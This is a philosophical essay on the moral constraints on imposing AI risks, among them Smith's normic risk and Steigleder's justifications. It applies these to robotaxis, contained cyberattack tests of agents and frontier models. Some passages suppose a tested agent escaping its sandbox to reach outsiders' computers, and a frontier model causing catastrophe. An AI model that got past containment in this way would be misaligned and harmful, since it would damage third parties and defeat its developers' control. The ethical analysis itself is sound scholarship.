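# Moral constraints on imposing AI risks on other people, and where they fail under uncertainty

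## What it is to impose a risk, and what a moral constraint is

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy that deals with acts that may harm someone. Philosophers came to it late, and many of their standard examples assume that the outcomes are known. In the trolley problem, one person dies if you turn the trolley and five die if you don't. Few ordinary choices are like this. Someone who drives to work does not know whether she will hit a cyclist, but she drives anyway, usually with good reason.

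People who build and deploy artificial intelligence impose risks as the driver does, but on a larger scale. Their systems may injure strangers, break into their computers or, on some accounts, do far worse, and hardly any of those strangers had a say. Deontological ethics (from the Greek *deon*, duty) judges acts by duties and rights and not by results alone, so it seems suited to complaints of this kind. But as Hansson (2004) put it in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, "Ethics still lives in a Newtonian world". Deontological duties mostly concern acts whose outcome the agent knows, so it is less clear whether they can deal with these complaints.

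### Risk and uncertainty

Specialists use the word "risk" in at least five ways, which Hansson illustrates with smoking. It can mean an unwanted event that may or may not occur, such as lung cancer, or a cause of such events, such as smoking. It can also mean a probability, as in the statement that the risk of smoking shortening a smoker's life may be as high as 50 per cent. Professional risk analysts usually mean an expected value, which is the probability of the event multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be. Decision theorists speak of "decision under risk" when the person choosing knows the probabilities. For moral purposes, it is enough to use "risk" in its ordinary sense of a chance of harm.

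Decision theorists speak of risk when the person choosing knows the probabilities, and of uncertainty when she does not know them or knows them too roughly. Strictly speaking, almost nothing except fair dice and coins qualifies as risk. Hansson concludes that nearly all real decisions are made under uncertainty, and that people who treat the odds as known have simplified them. This simplification can hide something important, such as the chance that experts who supply an exact figure have got it wrong. A layperson may reasonably wonder about that chance, and for her it may be the larger part of the danger. Uncertainty is deep when the evidence does not support precise probabilities or when nobody can list the possible outcomes.

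How much doubt a person may disregard also depends on the stakes. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and finding it empty. He would say that he knows it is unloaded, until somebody points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. A developer who claims to know that a system is safe is in much the same position, except that the risk falls on other people.

### Risks taken, imposed and exchanged

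To impose a risk on someone is to expose her to a chance of harm that she would not otherwise have faced. If no harm follows, the act was a pure risk imposition. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, give the example of a reckless driver who may have done wrong even though he hit nobody.

The phrase "would not otherwise have faced" can be read in two ways. Hansson asks whether a person who risks an outcome must raise its probability or need only contribute causally to it, and leaves the question open. Suppose a driverless car replaces a more dangerous human driver. A pedestrian on the route faces a new source of danger, but her overall chance of injury has fallen. If imposing a risk requires raising that overall chance, the operator has imposed none on her, but if adding a possible cause of injury is enough, the operator has imposed one and owes her a justification,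 which may be easy to give. The causal reading fits ordinary judgement better, since we would say that a surgeon imposes the risks of surgery even on a patient whom the operation makes safer.

Who bears a risk matters as well as its size. The same probability of death could describe a mountaineer who risks her own life and a factory owner who risks his workers' lives by cutting corners to make his fortune. In *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory*, Erman and Möller (2018) object to purely probabilistic treatments of risk because they cannot distinguish a risk that someone takes voluntarily from one that others impose on a person who does not accept it. Douglas and colleagues ask of any AI system who decides about the risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. With a robotaxi, the company makes decisions that expose both passengers and pedestrians to danger, but only the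 passengers get a ride.

Many risks are mutual, and Hansson reaches a principle for them by revising simpler ones. He presumes that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks what could override it. If a greater benefit to anyone were enough, others could exploit you. Requiring a greater benefit to you would be too strict, because you could veto a stranger's driving, which does you no good, and others could veto yours. But if we all let each other drive past our houses, we may all be better off. The risks and benefits we exchange can also differ in kind. You may live beside a factory whose product you never buy, while somebody far away breathes the fumes from making goods that you use. So Hansson turns to a social system of risk-taking that works to each person's advantage. He adds that the system must be equitable, because otherwise a protected upper class could leave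 all the dangerous work to a lower class whose members do only marginally better than they would outside society.

Driving passes this test fairly easily for people who drive. But few people can impose a similar risk on an AI company in return for the one it imposes on them, so a justification like Hansson's has to depend on what benefits they get from the wider system and whether their share is fair.

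### Constraints and totals

A constraint is a moral reason against doing a certain kind of act, such as killing, that holds even when doing it would prevent more acts of the same kind. Rawling, in *Deontology*, contrasts this with consequentialism, the view that the goodness of results determines what is right. A consequentialist thinks intentional killings are bad and wants as few of them as possible, so he may have to commit one to prevent several, which a deontologist who accepts the constraint would refuse to do. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, reserve the term for restrictions that do not stem from special relationships, so constraints protect strangers too. The standard example is a surgeon with five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. Killing the healthy patient would leave more people alive, but almost everyone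 condemns it.

Nobody may ever break an absolute constraint, whereas a moderate one gives way when enough is at stake. Suppose that a hidden nuclear device will kill a great many people unless someone tortures an innocent person. An absolutist refuses whatever the number. A moderate might forbid the torture to save two lives and allow it to save a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) sets out the trouble with this. Why a thousand and not nine hundred? And if the number in danger is one short, it may be permissible to pull an extra person into danger, so that killing an innocent to rescue them all becomes permissible as well. Those are real costs, though letting a million people die looks like a larger one. Anyone who concedes that an AI project breaks a constraint, and defends it by its enormous benefits, is in effect claiming that the stakes have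 reached the moderate's threshold. (That threshold is an amount of good or harm. A cut-off in the *probability* of harm is a separate proposal.)

Mainstream risk analysis takes a rival approach, in which imposing a risk is acceptable if its total benefits outweigh its total risks, with each bad outcome weighted by its probability. The best argument for this approach is that expected totals come close to actual totals in the long run. If a region can expect 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, then about a hundred more people a year will actually die without the rule. Hansson accepts this argument but shows that it holds only when there are many similar events whose random variations even out. It does not apply to a single choice between a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing fifty people and a one-in-ten chance of killing one, or to a nuclear war, which no policy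 of maximizing expected value can average out.

A total also doesn't show who bears the risk. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. If the manager sends in the only competent repairman, he has a 90 per cent chance of dying. If she vents the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so sending him in minimises expected deaths. Hansson argues that a rational person may still refuse to send him, out of fairness to the repairman and respect for his rights. The example supports his view less than he suggests, since the neighbours have rights too and venting will almost certainly kill some of them. But it does show that the distribution of a risk matters morally, as well as its total.

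Deontologists disagree about what constraints forbid, and whether constraints apply to AI developers depends on which view is right. One view, close to the Catholic doctrine of double effect, categorically forbids intending evil, as an end or as a means, but allows that someone who merely risks or foresees a death may be able to justify doing so by the good results. Other deontologists forbid using people without their consent. A company whose self-driving car runs over a pedestrian has neither intended her death nor used her, so a constraint protects her only if it forbids killing or endangering people, whatever the agent's purpose.

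Such a constraint presupposes that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. On Philippa Foot's account, someone does harm by starting or sustaining the sequence of events that leads to it, and allows harm by removing a barrier to that sequence or failing to stop it. Warren Quinn argued that the distinction matters because, if others could injure or kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you stood to lose, your body would not in any serious sense be yours. James Rachels challenged the distinction with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones comes to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives Quinn's reply, which is that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, so an unjustified killing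 and an unjustified letting die can be equally bad. That seems a good answer. The same entry distinguishes doing harm from making harm certain. A poisoner whose doses had a 20 per cent chance of failing has still killed her victim if he dies of them, so a developer who starts a harmful sequence cannot use the fact that the harm was only probable as a defence.

### Right on the facts and right on the evidence

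A constraint against killing is clear enough when the agent knows who will die. The philosopher Frank Jackson devised an example in 1991 for cases where she does not. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

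The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns a utility of −100 to John's death, +100 to a complete cure and +90 to a partial cure. Suppose that B and C are equally likely to be the cure. Then B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has 90, so Jill ought to prescribe A. On these figures, B has a higher expected utility than A only if Jill is more than 95 per cent sure that it is the cure. Even that threshold is too low, because the figures make John's death only as bad as clear skin is good. If death had a utility of −10,000, she would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure.

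In one sense, Jill ought to give whichever drug is in fact the cure. Philosophers call this the fact-relative "ought". Nobody with all the facts would choose A, so it is the one option Jill knows to be wrong in this sense, yet she is right to give it. The rule "do whatever is most likely to be right on the facts" therefore fails, because it favors B, which has an even chance of being right on the facts, over A, which has none. What Jill ought to do given her evidence is the evidence-relative "ought". There is also a belief-relative "ought", which depends on what she believes.

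A theory of duties needs the evidence-relative "ought" because people have to be able to act on their duties. Jill cannot follow the instruction to give the drug that in fact cures, because she does not know which drug that is. Blame also depends on what she could have known. If she gambled on B and John recovered, she would still deserve blame. Without this standard, a pure risk imposition could never be wrong. Hansson describes an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy transport, although it has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing, and the load gets across. Judged by what happened, she did the right thing, which is hard to believe. Evidence is also a better standard than belief. If belief were the standard, a firm that sincerely thought its system harmless, despite its own test results showing otherwise, would have done nothing wrong.

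Erman and Möller doubt that usability settles the matter. Philosophers dispute whether a moral theory has to guide action, and a hedonistic utilitarian can hold that rightness depends on what actually happens, even if no one could have foreseen it. This is a fair point about theories of rightness, but it has less force against duties owed to people in danger, because the pedestrian's claim on the driver is about how she drives now, given what she can see.

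Jill's choice is simpler than choices about AI in that only John stands to gain or lose, so adding up the gains and losses wrongs nobody. If B's possible benefits went to the hospital's shareholders while John still faced the chance of death, the sum would no longer settle whether he had a complaint.

### Three cases

A company runs a fleet of driverless cars on public roads. Its passengers choose to ride, but cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers encounter the cars without choosing to. Once the cars have driven enough miles, the company and its regulators can measure the crash rate.

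A developer tests AI agents, which are programs that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. To find out whether an agent could carry out a cyberattack, the developer gives it practice targets in an environment it should not be able to leave. If the containment fails, the agent may reach computers whose owners have nothing to do with the test. Douglas and colleagues observe that developers of machine-learning systems can control the training data but cannot predict the output. This unpredictability is a reason to run such tests, but it also makes them dangerous.

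A laboratory trains or releases a frontier model, an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at its time. Some informed people believe such a model could cause a catastrophe. Others put the chance near zero, and neither group has a record of past cases that would settle the dispute.

The fleet comes closest to risk in the decision theorist's sense, because a frequency can be estimated from many similar trips, although a software update or a new city makes that estimate less reliable. The agents' developer can learn something from earlier tests, but each new agent may be able to do things its predecessors could not. The frontier model involves deep uncertainty, and the long-run argument for adding up totals does not apply to it.

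Nobody can say before a crash which pedestrian the car will hit, but she can be identified afterwards. The owner of an invaded computer can also be identified if someone notices the intrusion. Sometimes victims stay unknown even after the harm. Hansson compares two chemicals that each cause five cancers among 1,000 people. One causes a liver cancer that hardly occurs otherwise, so every patient is a known victim. The other raises the number of leukaemia cases from ten to fifteen, and nobody can find out which five the chemical caused. When a widely used model spreads harm thinly over a population, it could be similarly impossible to tell who the victims are. A catastrophe might harm nearly everyone alive, as well as people not yet born.

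Whether it is permissible to impose a risk may depend partly on whether the harm could be repaired. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* defends the principle that it is wrong to impose a risk of a reparable but not compensable harm when the harm exceeds what anyone could realistically repair. A car company can pay for a broken leg and a wrecked bicycle, and it can support a dead cyclist's family, but it can do nothing for the cyclist. The owner of a damaged computer can restore it from a backup but cannot make leaked data private again. The worst outcomes people fear from a frontier model might leave nobody to repair the harm.

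## A right not to be put at risk

A loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber under the hammer is empty, and B, who is asleep, never finds out. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, uses this case of pure risk imposition to argue that A has infringed one of B's rights, which is worse than merely behaving badly. No amount of amusement could justify what A did. B or a bystander could have used force to stop it, and the state could punish A for it. But A has not harmed B, so the right can't be B's right not to be harmed. The natural suggestion is that each of us has a second right, which others infringe when they expose us to a chance of harm.

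AI companies can also put people at risk without harming them. Suppose a developer leaves a gap in its test environment through which its agents could reach outside computers, but the agents never happen to find it. If people have a right not to be put at risk, the owners of those computers may have a complaint even though nothing has happened to them.

### Whether the risk is already a harm

If a risk were itself a harm, the right not to be harmed would already cover it, and people would not need a separate right not to be put at risk. In *Is Risk a Harm?*, Finkelstein (2003) argues that risk is a harm, distinguishing the "risk-harm" of being in danger from the "outcome-harm" that may follow. In her example, a pilot neglects to repair an engine and takes passengers up anyway. The passengers would rather be among people whose planes are sound, but he has put them among people who die in crashes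 more often. If a person's life goes worse whenever the world is not as she wants, he has made their lives worse even if the plane lands safely.

The desire-based view faces two difficulties. First, not everyone prefers to avoid risk. A baby on the plane has no views about engines, and a passenger who enjoys danger might prefer the faulty plane, but the pilot seems to wrong them as much as he wrongs anyone else on board. Second, the probability of death depends on how we group the passengers. Perhaps half of the people who fly with this defect die, while hardly any of the people who fly on Thursdays do. A passenger on a Thursday flight with the defect belongs to both groups, so whether the pilot has frustrated her wish to avoid an even chance of death depends on which group we use. Whether she has a broken leg does not depend on how we group her. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends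 the desire-based view while conceding that it is widely unpopular. A defender could answer the second difficulty by saying that the relevant group is the one that best fits the evidence, but this would not explain how the pilot wrongs the baby.

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry has a more general objection. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) illustrates it with a toxin that makes a quarter of exposed workers ill. If the world is deterministic, each worker's constitution already settles whether he will fall ill, so the 25 per cent figure describes the group and our ignorance about its members, not the condition of any one worker. Steigleder replies that some toxins leave a hidden change in everyone exposed, so that each worker will get the disease if something else happens later. Those workers are more vulnerable than before, and it makes sense to call that a harm. This seems right, but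 it only covers risks that change the person, and B's body is the same after A pulls the trigger as it was before.

John Oberdiek agrees with Perry that risks are not harms, but thinks that imposing a risk on people wrongs them by taking away safe options. If someone hides traps in the ground around you, you have fewer safe ways to walk, even if you never step in one or learn that they exist. Similarly, if every red car of a certain model will explode and the blue ones won't, a buyer has lost the option of safely driving a red one. This is true whether or not she knows it, and however we sort the cars into groups.

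Steigleder raises two objections. The first is that workers who are immune to the toxin lose no safe option by breathing it. One could answer that they have to treat the air as unsafe, since they can't tell whether they are immune. But then the loss of options comes from the danger of harm, and Oberdiek needed it to be independent of that danger. The second is that losing options is often no grounds for complaint. Holes dug in a pavement for pipe repairs restrict where people can walk, but nobody minds much if the holes are fenced and there is a way round. Oberdiek could perhaps reply that pedestrians still have enough safe routes, so the first objection is more serious. It also applies to the revolver case, because the chamber was empty and B could have gone on sleeping safely.

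A complaint about being put at risk may not require a loss at all. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. On several plausible accounts she wrongs him, and whether she also harms him is a further question. Steigleder explains how there can be a wrong without a harm. If others must respect your claim to your life, they can't be free to act in ways that might kill you for no good reason. In his example, a man picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, aims at his companion and fires. The pistol is empty, so there was never any real danger, but he should have acted on what a reasonable person would assume, that it might be loaded. This explanation is better than Finkelstein's or Oberdiek's because it accounts for the sleeping B's complaint without having to identify a loss.

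### Thomson's stove

Steigleder's explanation works only if what people owe one another depends on the evidence, and Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that it does. In her 1985 paper "Imposing Risks", she imagined turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She claimed that she ought not to have caused the death, but that turning on the stove was permissible. These claims seem incompatible, since she caused the death by turning on the stove.

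In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) took a firmer position. A man comes home and flips his hallway light switch, as he does every night. Through coincidences nobody could have predicted, this releases electricity in the house next door and badly burns his neighbour. Thomson holds that he infringed the neighbour's claim not to be harmed, although he was not at fault. She asks us to imagine knowing what will happen and telling him that flipping the switch would violate a right if we shared our knowledge, but not if we kept it to ourselves. That would be a weird thing to say, and she takes the weirdness as a sign that rights depend on the facts.

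If all rights are like this, it is unclear what a right against risk could add. Someone who is harmed can already complain of the harm. If no harm follows, the act was never going to hurt anyone, so it infringed no claim against harm and the sleeping B has no complaint.

That is hard to accept, and Thomson's argument doesn't require it. Jill, the physician with three drugs, ought to give the partial remedy given what she knows, and it isn't strange that she ought to give the cure instead if someone tells her which drug it is. We should warn the man at the switch because he would not want to burn his neighbour and can't avoid doing so without our help. One can accept Thomson's claim against harm and add a claim that depends on the evidence, so that B has a complaint too.

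But adding a right that depends on the evidence seems to cover every act that *might* do harm, which is nearly everything anyone does. Thomson's view avoids this problem, because most people who make toast harm nobody by it and so infringe no claim.

### The paralysis problem

The argument against a right not to be put at risk starts from Smith's example of making toast. When A puts bread in his toaster and presses the lever, there is a chance, perhaps one in billions, that he will start a fire that kills his neighbour.

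1. Each person has a right that others not expose her to any risk of harm.
2. Making toast exposes the neighbour to a risk of death, and nearly every other ordinary act exposes somebody to some risk.
3. It is always wrong to infringe a right.
4. So it is wrong to make toast, and nearly everything else people do is wrong too.

Sune Holm, one of the philosophers Smith answers, calls this the problem of paralysis. (Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have a separate paralysis argument, about the remote effects of ordinary acts.) The problem is worst for people who believe in very strong rights. Sobel's *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* notes that if we had powerful rights against trivial risks, such as the risk from planes overhead, we would have little liberty left. Some philosophers have concluded that rights can't deal with risk. McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*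 cites Robert Nozick, who found it "difficult to see" how a natural rights theory could solve the problem, and Dennis McKerlie, who argued that no adequate theory of rights could explain the relevant facts.

McCarthy himself rejects the third premise. Suppose you fall suddenly ill and will die unless you take a drug from a stranger's large supply, with no time to ask. You infringe his property right if you take it, but you may take it all the same. In the same way, McCarthy thinks, the person making toast infringes his neighbour's right permissibly. (He also has a proposal about compensation.)

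Smith shows that the argument works with a weaker third premise, that nobody may infringe a right merely for a small pleasure. The sick person needed the drug to stay alive, whereas A could have eaten his bread untoasted. A right that a wish for toast could outweigh would protect you very little. Saying that constraints are moderate rather than absolute therefore doesn't help here, since almost nothing is at stake in making toast.

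### Decker's charge of hypocrisy

The blogger Nicholas Decker uses the same argument to defend building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he accepts that AGI might cause human extinction. He would build it anyway, because everyone now alive will die without it and he sees no other plausible way to prevent that. He argues that a deontologist can hardly object without hypocrisy, because AGI only raises the possibility that people will die, and we also do that when we drive to work, or talk to someone and give them the flu. So the fact that an act puts lives at risk can't settle whether it is wrong, and he thinks a deontologist who then disputes the numbers has "acceded to consequentialism".

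The charge of inconsistency succeeds against an opponent who drives to work but thinks nobody may ever expose another person to a risk of death without consent. It doesn't show whether this opponent should give up driving or the principle, and they could instead hold that some risks wrong people and others don't. The question is then whether AGI shares the feature that makes driving permissible, and Decker doesn't say what that feature is.

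His example of the flu suggests one answer. A column from the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, discusses Mulkeen's proposal that we do no wrong in spreading germs when we breathe and talk, because we have no reasonable alternative. A laboratory does have an alternative, since it can decline to train a model. Driving is also harder to excuse in this way, since many drivers could take the bus. Decker would presumably reply that we have no reasonable alternative to AGI either, if the alternative is that everyone dies. That reply would rely on a claim about what AGI will do for us, which needs its own argument.

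Decker's point about numbers is weaker, because using probabilities doesn't make someone a consequentialist. Someone who has promised to meet a friend at noon may check how often the 11.15 train runs late to find out what she has to do to keep her promise. Weighing risks doesn't commit anyone to adding up welfare either. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating defends safety standards that demand more precaution than would be efficient. Regulators have to estimate risks to apply such standards, but Keating bases the standards on the value of autonomy, not on welfare.

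Still, Decker is right that a deontologist who drives to work owes us an account of which risks are wrong.

### Improbable harms and abnormal harms

Smith gives a counterexample to the simplest account, on which a right against risk covers only risks above some numerical threshold and the risk from making toast falls below it. Suppose there are 100,000 revolvers, one of which holds a single bullet. A picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at B. If each revolver has six chambers, the chance that B dies is one in 600,000. With enough revolvers, it would be lower than the chance that A's toast kills his neighbour. But A still may not do this for fun, and B may still use force to stop him.

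McCarthy, following Thomson, suggests that the difference lies in intention, since the point of Russian roulette is to impose a risk and the point of making toast is not. Smith tests this by changing the cases. In the first, A's toaster is broken, and somebody offers him toast if he will play Russian roulette on B with 100,000 revolvers. A wants only the toast, but what he does is hardly any better than in the original game. In the second, A does not want toast and switches on his toaster purely to endanger his neighbour. He is a nasty man, but it would be absurd to break his fingers to stop him.

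Smith thinks the difference is that we would need an explanation if the toast killed someone but not if the revolver did. The bullet has to be somewhere, and the chamber that A fires is as normal a place for it as any other. If a neighbour died because A made toast, we would ask whether the wiring was faulty, whether there was a gas leak, or why A didn't put the fire out. An outcome can be normal in this sense even if it is improbable. Any particular set of winning lottery numbers is very improbable, but no set needs more explanation than another.

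So besides probabilistic risk there is what Smith calls normic risk. To define it, he ranks possible worlds by how normal they are, with the most normal at rank 0. The abnormality of a harm, given an act, is

(lowest rank at which the act causes the harm) − (lowest rank at which the agent performs the act).

In Russian roulette, some of the most normal worlds in which A fires are worlds in which B dies, so the abnormality is 0 − 0 = 0 however many revolvers there are. If the most normal worlds in which A's toast kills his neighbour have rank 3, because several things have to go wrong, then the abnormality is 3. The lower the abnormality, the higher the normic risk. Smith proposes that we have a right that others not act in ways for which the abnormality of our being harmed falls below some threshold. With a suitable threshold, A infringes this right when he plays roulette but not when he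 makes toast, which blocks the paralysis argument at its first premise.

Smith tentatively suggests that abnormality matters morally because it limits responsibility. If A's toast leads to a fatal fire, the death is partly due to faulty wiring or a gas leak that A neither knew about nor controlled. But if A shoots B, he is fully responsible, no matter how many revolvers he had to choose from.

A driverless car on an ordinary trip seems like the toaster. If it hits a cyclist, investigators will look for a blocked sensor, a mapping error or a van that hid her from view. But suppose the company knows that its cars often fail to detect people in dark clothes at night. Then a collision with someone in dark clothes at night needs no further explanation, and the company infringes the rights of everyone who walks home at night in a dark coat.

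Smith's account has trouble with the fleet as a whole. Normic risk does not build up across a group. If a member of the group is harmed in one of the most normal worlds, that member faces the highest normic risk, so the risk to the group can never be high while the risk to each member is low. Suppose a fleet is so large that, by the company's own statistics, a year without a serious crash is almost impossible. If the most normal years include a serious crash, then somebody faces the highest normic risk, and since the pedestrians are much alike, they probably all do. Running the fleet would then infringe everyone's rights, however safe each car was. To avoid this, Smith has to say that the most normal years have no serious crashes, even though such a year would almost never happen.

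Smith accepts something close to this in a case adapted from McCarthy. Someone can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his one neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If he uses the river, the chance of harming at least one person is nearly two in three. But if fences and trespass laws keep people away from the river, any harm to someone downstream would need special explanation, and Smith makes the large concession that the river may then be the better choice. He advises those who disagree to look for something other than individual rights to explain why. His point about responsibility also doesn't carry over well to companies. Someone making toast knows nothing about the fault that starts his fire, but a fleet operator knows roughly how many sensors will fail this year and decides how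 often to inspect them.

With the agents, the risk depends a good deal on how we describe the test. Smith himself says that different descriptions may give different risks and that hard cases would need a more principled approach. If we describe the test as running a program in a sealed environment, it looks safe, since an escape would mean that something had gone wrong with the seal. But the developer is running a program that searches for weaknesses in computer systems, inside a system that the developer has not fully checked for weaknesses. This description is fairer because it includes what the developer knows, and under it an escape needs no more explanation than a bullet in the firing chamber. The containment does resemble the fence by the river, but the people who climbed that fence were partly responsible for what happened to them, while here the developer's own program would get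 past the barrier.

People disagree about which outcomes of training the frontier model would need explaining. Some think we should expect catastrophe when someone builds a system more capable than its makers and does not know how to control it. Others think catastrophe would happen only after a series of unlikely failures. Training the model is like playing roulette with everyone if the first group is right, even if the probability of disaster is low, and more like making toast if the second group is right. Smith's theory explains why this disagreement matters but can't resolve it.

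### The agent's own right to act

Steigleder starts from the fact that people who impose risks have rights too. He proposes two principles. The first gives each person a right not to be put at risk of relevant harm without a good enough reason. The second gives each person a limited right to do things that impose risks on others. If the first right always prevailed, people could do very little, and since all of us sometimes impose risks and are sometimes exposed to them, we would all have less freedom than we could have had. The first principle still takes priority, because the agent can decide whether to act, while the people exposed have to bear the consequences of that decision.

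He then divides risks into two kinds. With F-risks (F for freedom), a general ban would restrict agents too much, so people may normally impose them. With W-risks (W for well-being), a general permission would give too little protection to the people exposed, so imposing these risks requires a special justification.

A risk can be an F-risk because the harm is unlikely and would be minor or almost fully compensable. Steigleder's example is a woman who drinks coffee while reading a borrowed book. If she spills coffee on the book, she can buy the owner a new copy. But she should put the coffee away if she can't afford a new copy, or if the book is a first edition that the author signed for the owner's grandfather. He also thinks that someone with a heavy cold doesn't have to isolate herself, though she should keep her distance and try not to sneeze on people.

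A risk of death to single individuals can also be an F-risk if the agent can, and does, control it well enough to be sufficiently certain that it won't materialise. Steigleder counts the risk from careful driving as an F-risk, though he admits that the example is controversial. He argues that an attentive driver who follows the rules can, in principle, make sure not to hit a pedestrian who also follows them. If she drives carelessly, the same risk becomes a W-risk. This answers Decker better than pointing out that drivers endanger one another, because it also applies to pedestrians who never drive.

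It may be too optimistic about driving. Brakes fail, and careful drivers have heart attacks. One driver can be sufficiently certain that she won't kill anybody today, but a company that sends out thousands of cars every day can't be certain that none of them will kill anybody this year. As Steigleder says of the toxin, if enough people are exposed, we can be sure that some will fall ill. So even if each trip is an F-risk, the fleet looks like a W-risk, and the company needs to justify it.

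Steigleder accepts three justifications for imposing a risk on others. The first is that those affected have given informed and voluntary consent. The second is that the risk protects a more important right, as when someone endangers another person's property to save a life. He calls the third "normative inevitability". It applies when the risk is part of a social practice that prevents greater risks, and nothing safer could prevent them. The practice must leave everyone affected better protected overall, and society must help those who are harmed. A fleet of driverless cars could pass this test if it hits fewer people than human drivers would and victims can count on help. Being cheaper than taxis would not be enough, because Steigleder does not let anyone impose such risks on some people only to improve the opportunities of others.

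An agent developer can claim the coffee drinker's freedom only if the worst it could do to outsiders is damage it can make good. A wiped server with a backup might qualify, but leaked medical records do not, so the developer needs a stronger justification. Preventing the greater danger of releasing an untested agent is a weak justification for testing, because the developer built the agent and could avoid that danger by not releasing it. The justification is stronger if others will build such agents anyway and people need to know what they can do. Even then, it does not cover risks that the developer could remove by testing on machines with no connection to the outside world.

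Steigleder's theory is strictest about the frontier model. Risks that appear controllable still count as W-risks if they would affect a great many people, so being careful doesn't entitle a laboratory to impose risks the way it entitles a driver. The possibility that the model might save many lives isn't enough either. Steigleder thinks a very good chance of saving people might justify a smaller risk to others, but only in particular emergencies, and he rules out practices that impose such a risk permanently. The remaining possible justification is normative inevitability. Decker's argument almost fits, since AGI might remove the danger of death from disease and old age. But he would have to show that nothing safer could do it and that each person exposed would be better protected. The second condition is harder to meet for a healthy child than for a man of ninety. There would also be no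 society left to help the victims if the worst happened.

### Normality without a track record

Both replies rely on some idea of what normally happens. Smith asks whether a harm would be abnormal, and Steigleder's first kind of F-risk requires that harm normally does not occur. Nobody has seen what normally happens with a new technology.

Another approach is to judge risks by custom. Nozick suggested that Russian roulette differs from activities such as driving and mining because it has no value to society and is not a normal or important part of people's lives. Smith objects that making toast would be no worse if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and that an old village tradition of shooting at sleeping neighbours would make little if any difference to how wrong the shooting was. The Mises Institute column criticises Mulkeen's proposal on similar grounds, because it relies on what people regard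 as a normal activity and therefore largely on convention. Custom would be a particularly bad guide for AI, because training a dangerous model would be abnormal for the first laboratory but normal by the tenth, even though the tenth model might be the most dangerous.

Smith's own notion does better, because whether a harm needs explaining does not depend on how often it has happened. The first toaster also had no track record, but its maker could trace how the current heated the wire and toasted the bread, and could list what would have to go wrong before the house burned down. On this view, a developer needs to understand how the system works. That is a demanding requirement for machine learning because, as Douglas and colleagues point out, developers control the training data but can't predict the output. If developers can't say what the system will do when everything goes right, they can't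 identify which harms would be departures from that.

Steigleder's theory suggests that when nobody knows whether a new technology's possible harms are normal or abnormal, the burden of proof should depend on how grave the harms are and whether they can be repaired. Treating every harm as normal until someone shows otherwise would bring back paralysis, at least for inventors, while treating every harm as abnormal would be worse, because a company would gain more freedom the less it found out about its product. Where the possible harm is small or the inventor can make it good, she may go ahead without proving much. Where it is grave and irreparable, permission requires more justification than prohibition does, because the people exposed can't protect themselves by deciding not to act. The developer of a frontier model would then have to identify the particular failures that must occur before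 the model could kill anyone, and show that it has guarded against them. It could not rely on no such model having killed anyone yet, because the same was true of the first plane with a defective engine until it crashed.

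## Probability thresholds

A developer who cannot show that a harm would be abnormal might still try to show that it is improbable. That could be enough on the threshold view, which forbids an act only if its probability of breaking a constraint exceeds a set level. The level might be 0.1 per cent for killing an innocent person and higher for breaking a promise.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, explains why people who believe in absolute constraints might adopt a probability threshold. If they forbid every act that has any chance of breaking a constraint, they face the paralysis problem again. If they apply the constraint only when the agent is certain to break it, it hardly ever applies, because almost nothing is certain. A threshold between zero and certainty avoids both results. No benefit can justify an act whose chance of breaking the constraint is above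 the threshold, but a large enough benefit can justify one whose chance is below it.

Smith's 100,000 revolvers remain a problem for this view. It can forbid that game even when the risk is below the threshold, because A's amusement is too small a benefit. But toast is no more valuable, so the view would also have to forbid making toast at the same odds. A threshold therefore can't fully explain which risks are permissible, though it might still mark the probability above which no benefit can justify a risk.

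### Why any particular number?

The philosopher Douglas Portmore has objected that probability thresholds seem arbitrary, as have Jackson and Smith (2016) in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology*. If the limit for killing an innocent person is 0.1 per cent, why isn't it 0.2 or 0.01? Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* divides this objection into two worries. The first is that no number seems better justified than its neighbours, and it is unclear how we could find out which is right. The second is that it seems odd that such a number should exist at all. Suppose you can't remember whether you promised to help a friend this afternoon. It is hard to believe that going to a football match instead is permissible if the chance that you promised is 27 per cent, but forbidden if it is 28.

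A regulator need not worry much about this. A town sets a speed limit of 30 miles an hour because it needs a number that drivers can read and the police can enforce, and 30 is in the right region, even though driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 31. An AI regulator could defend a limit of 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent in the same way.

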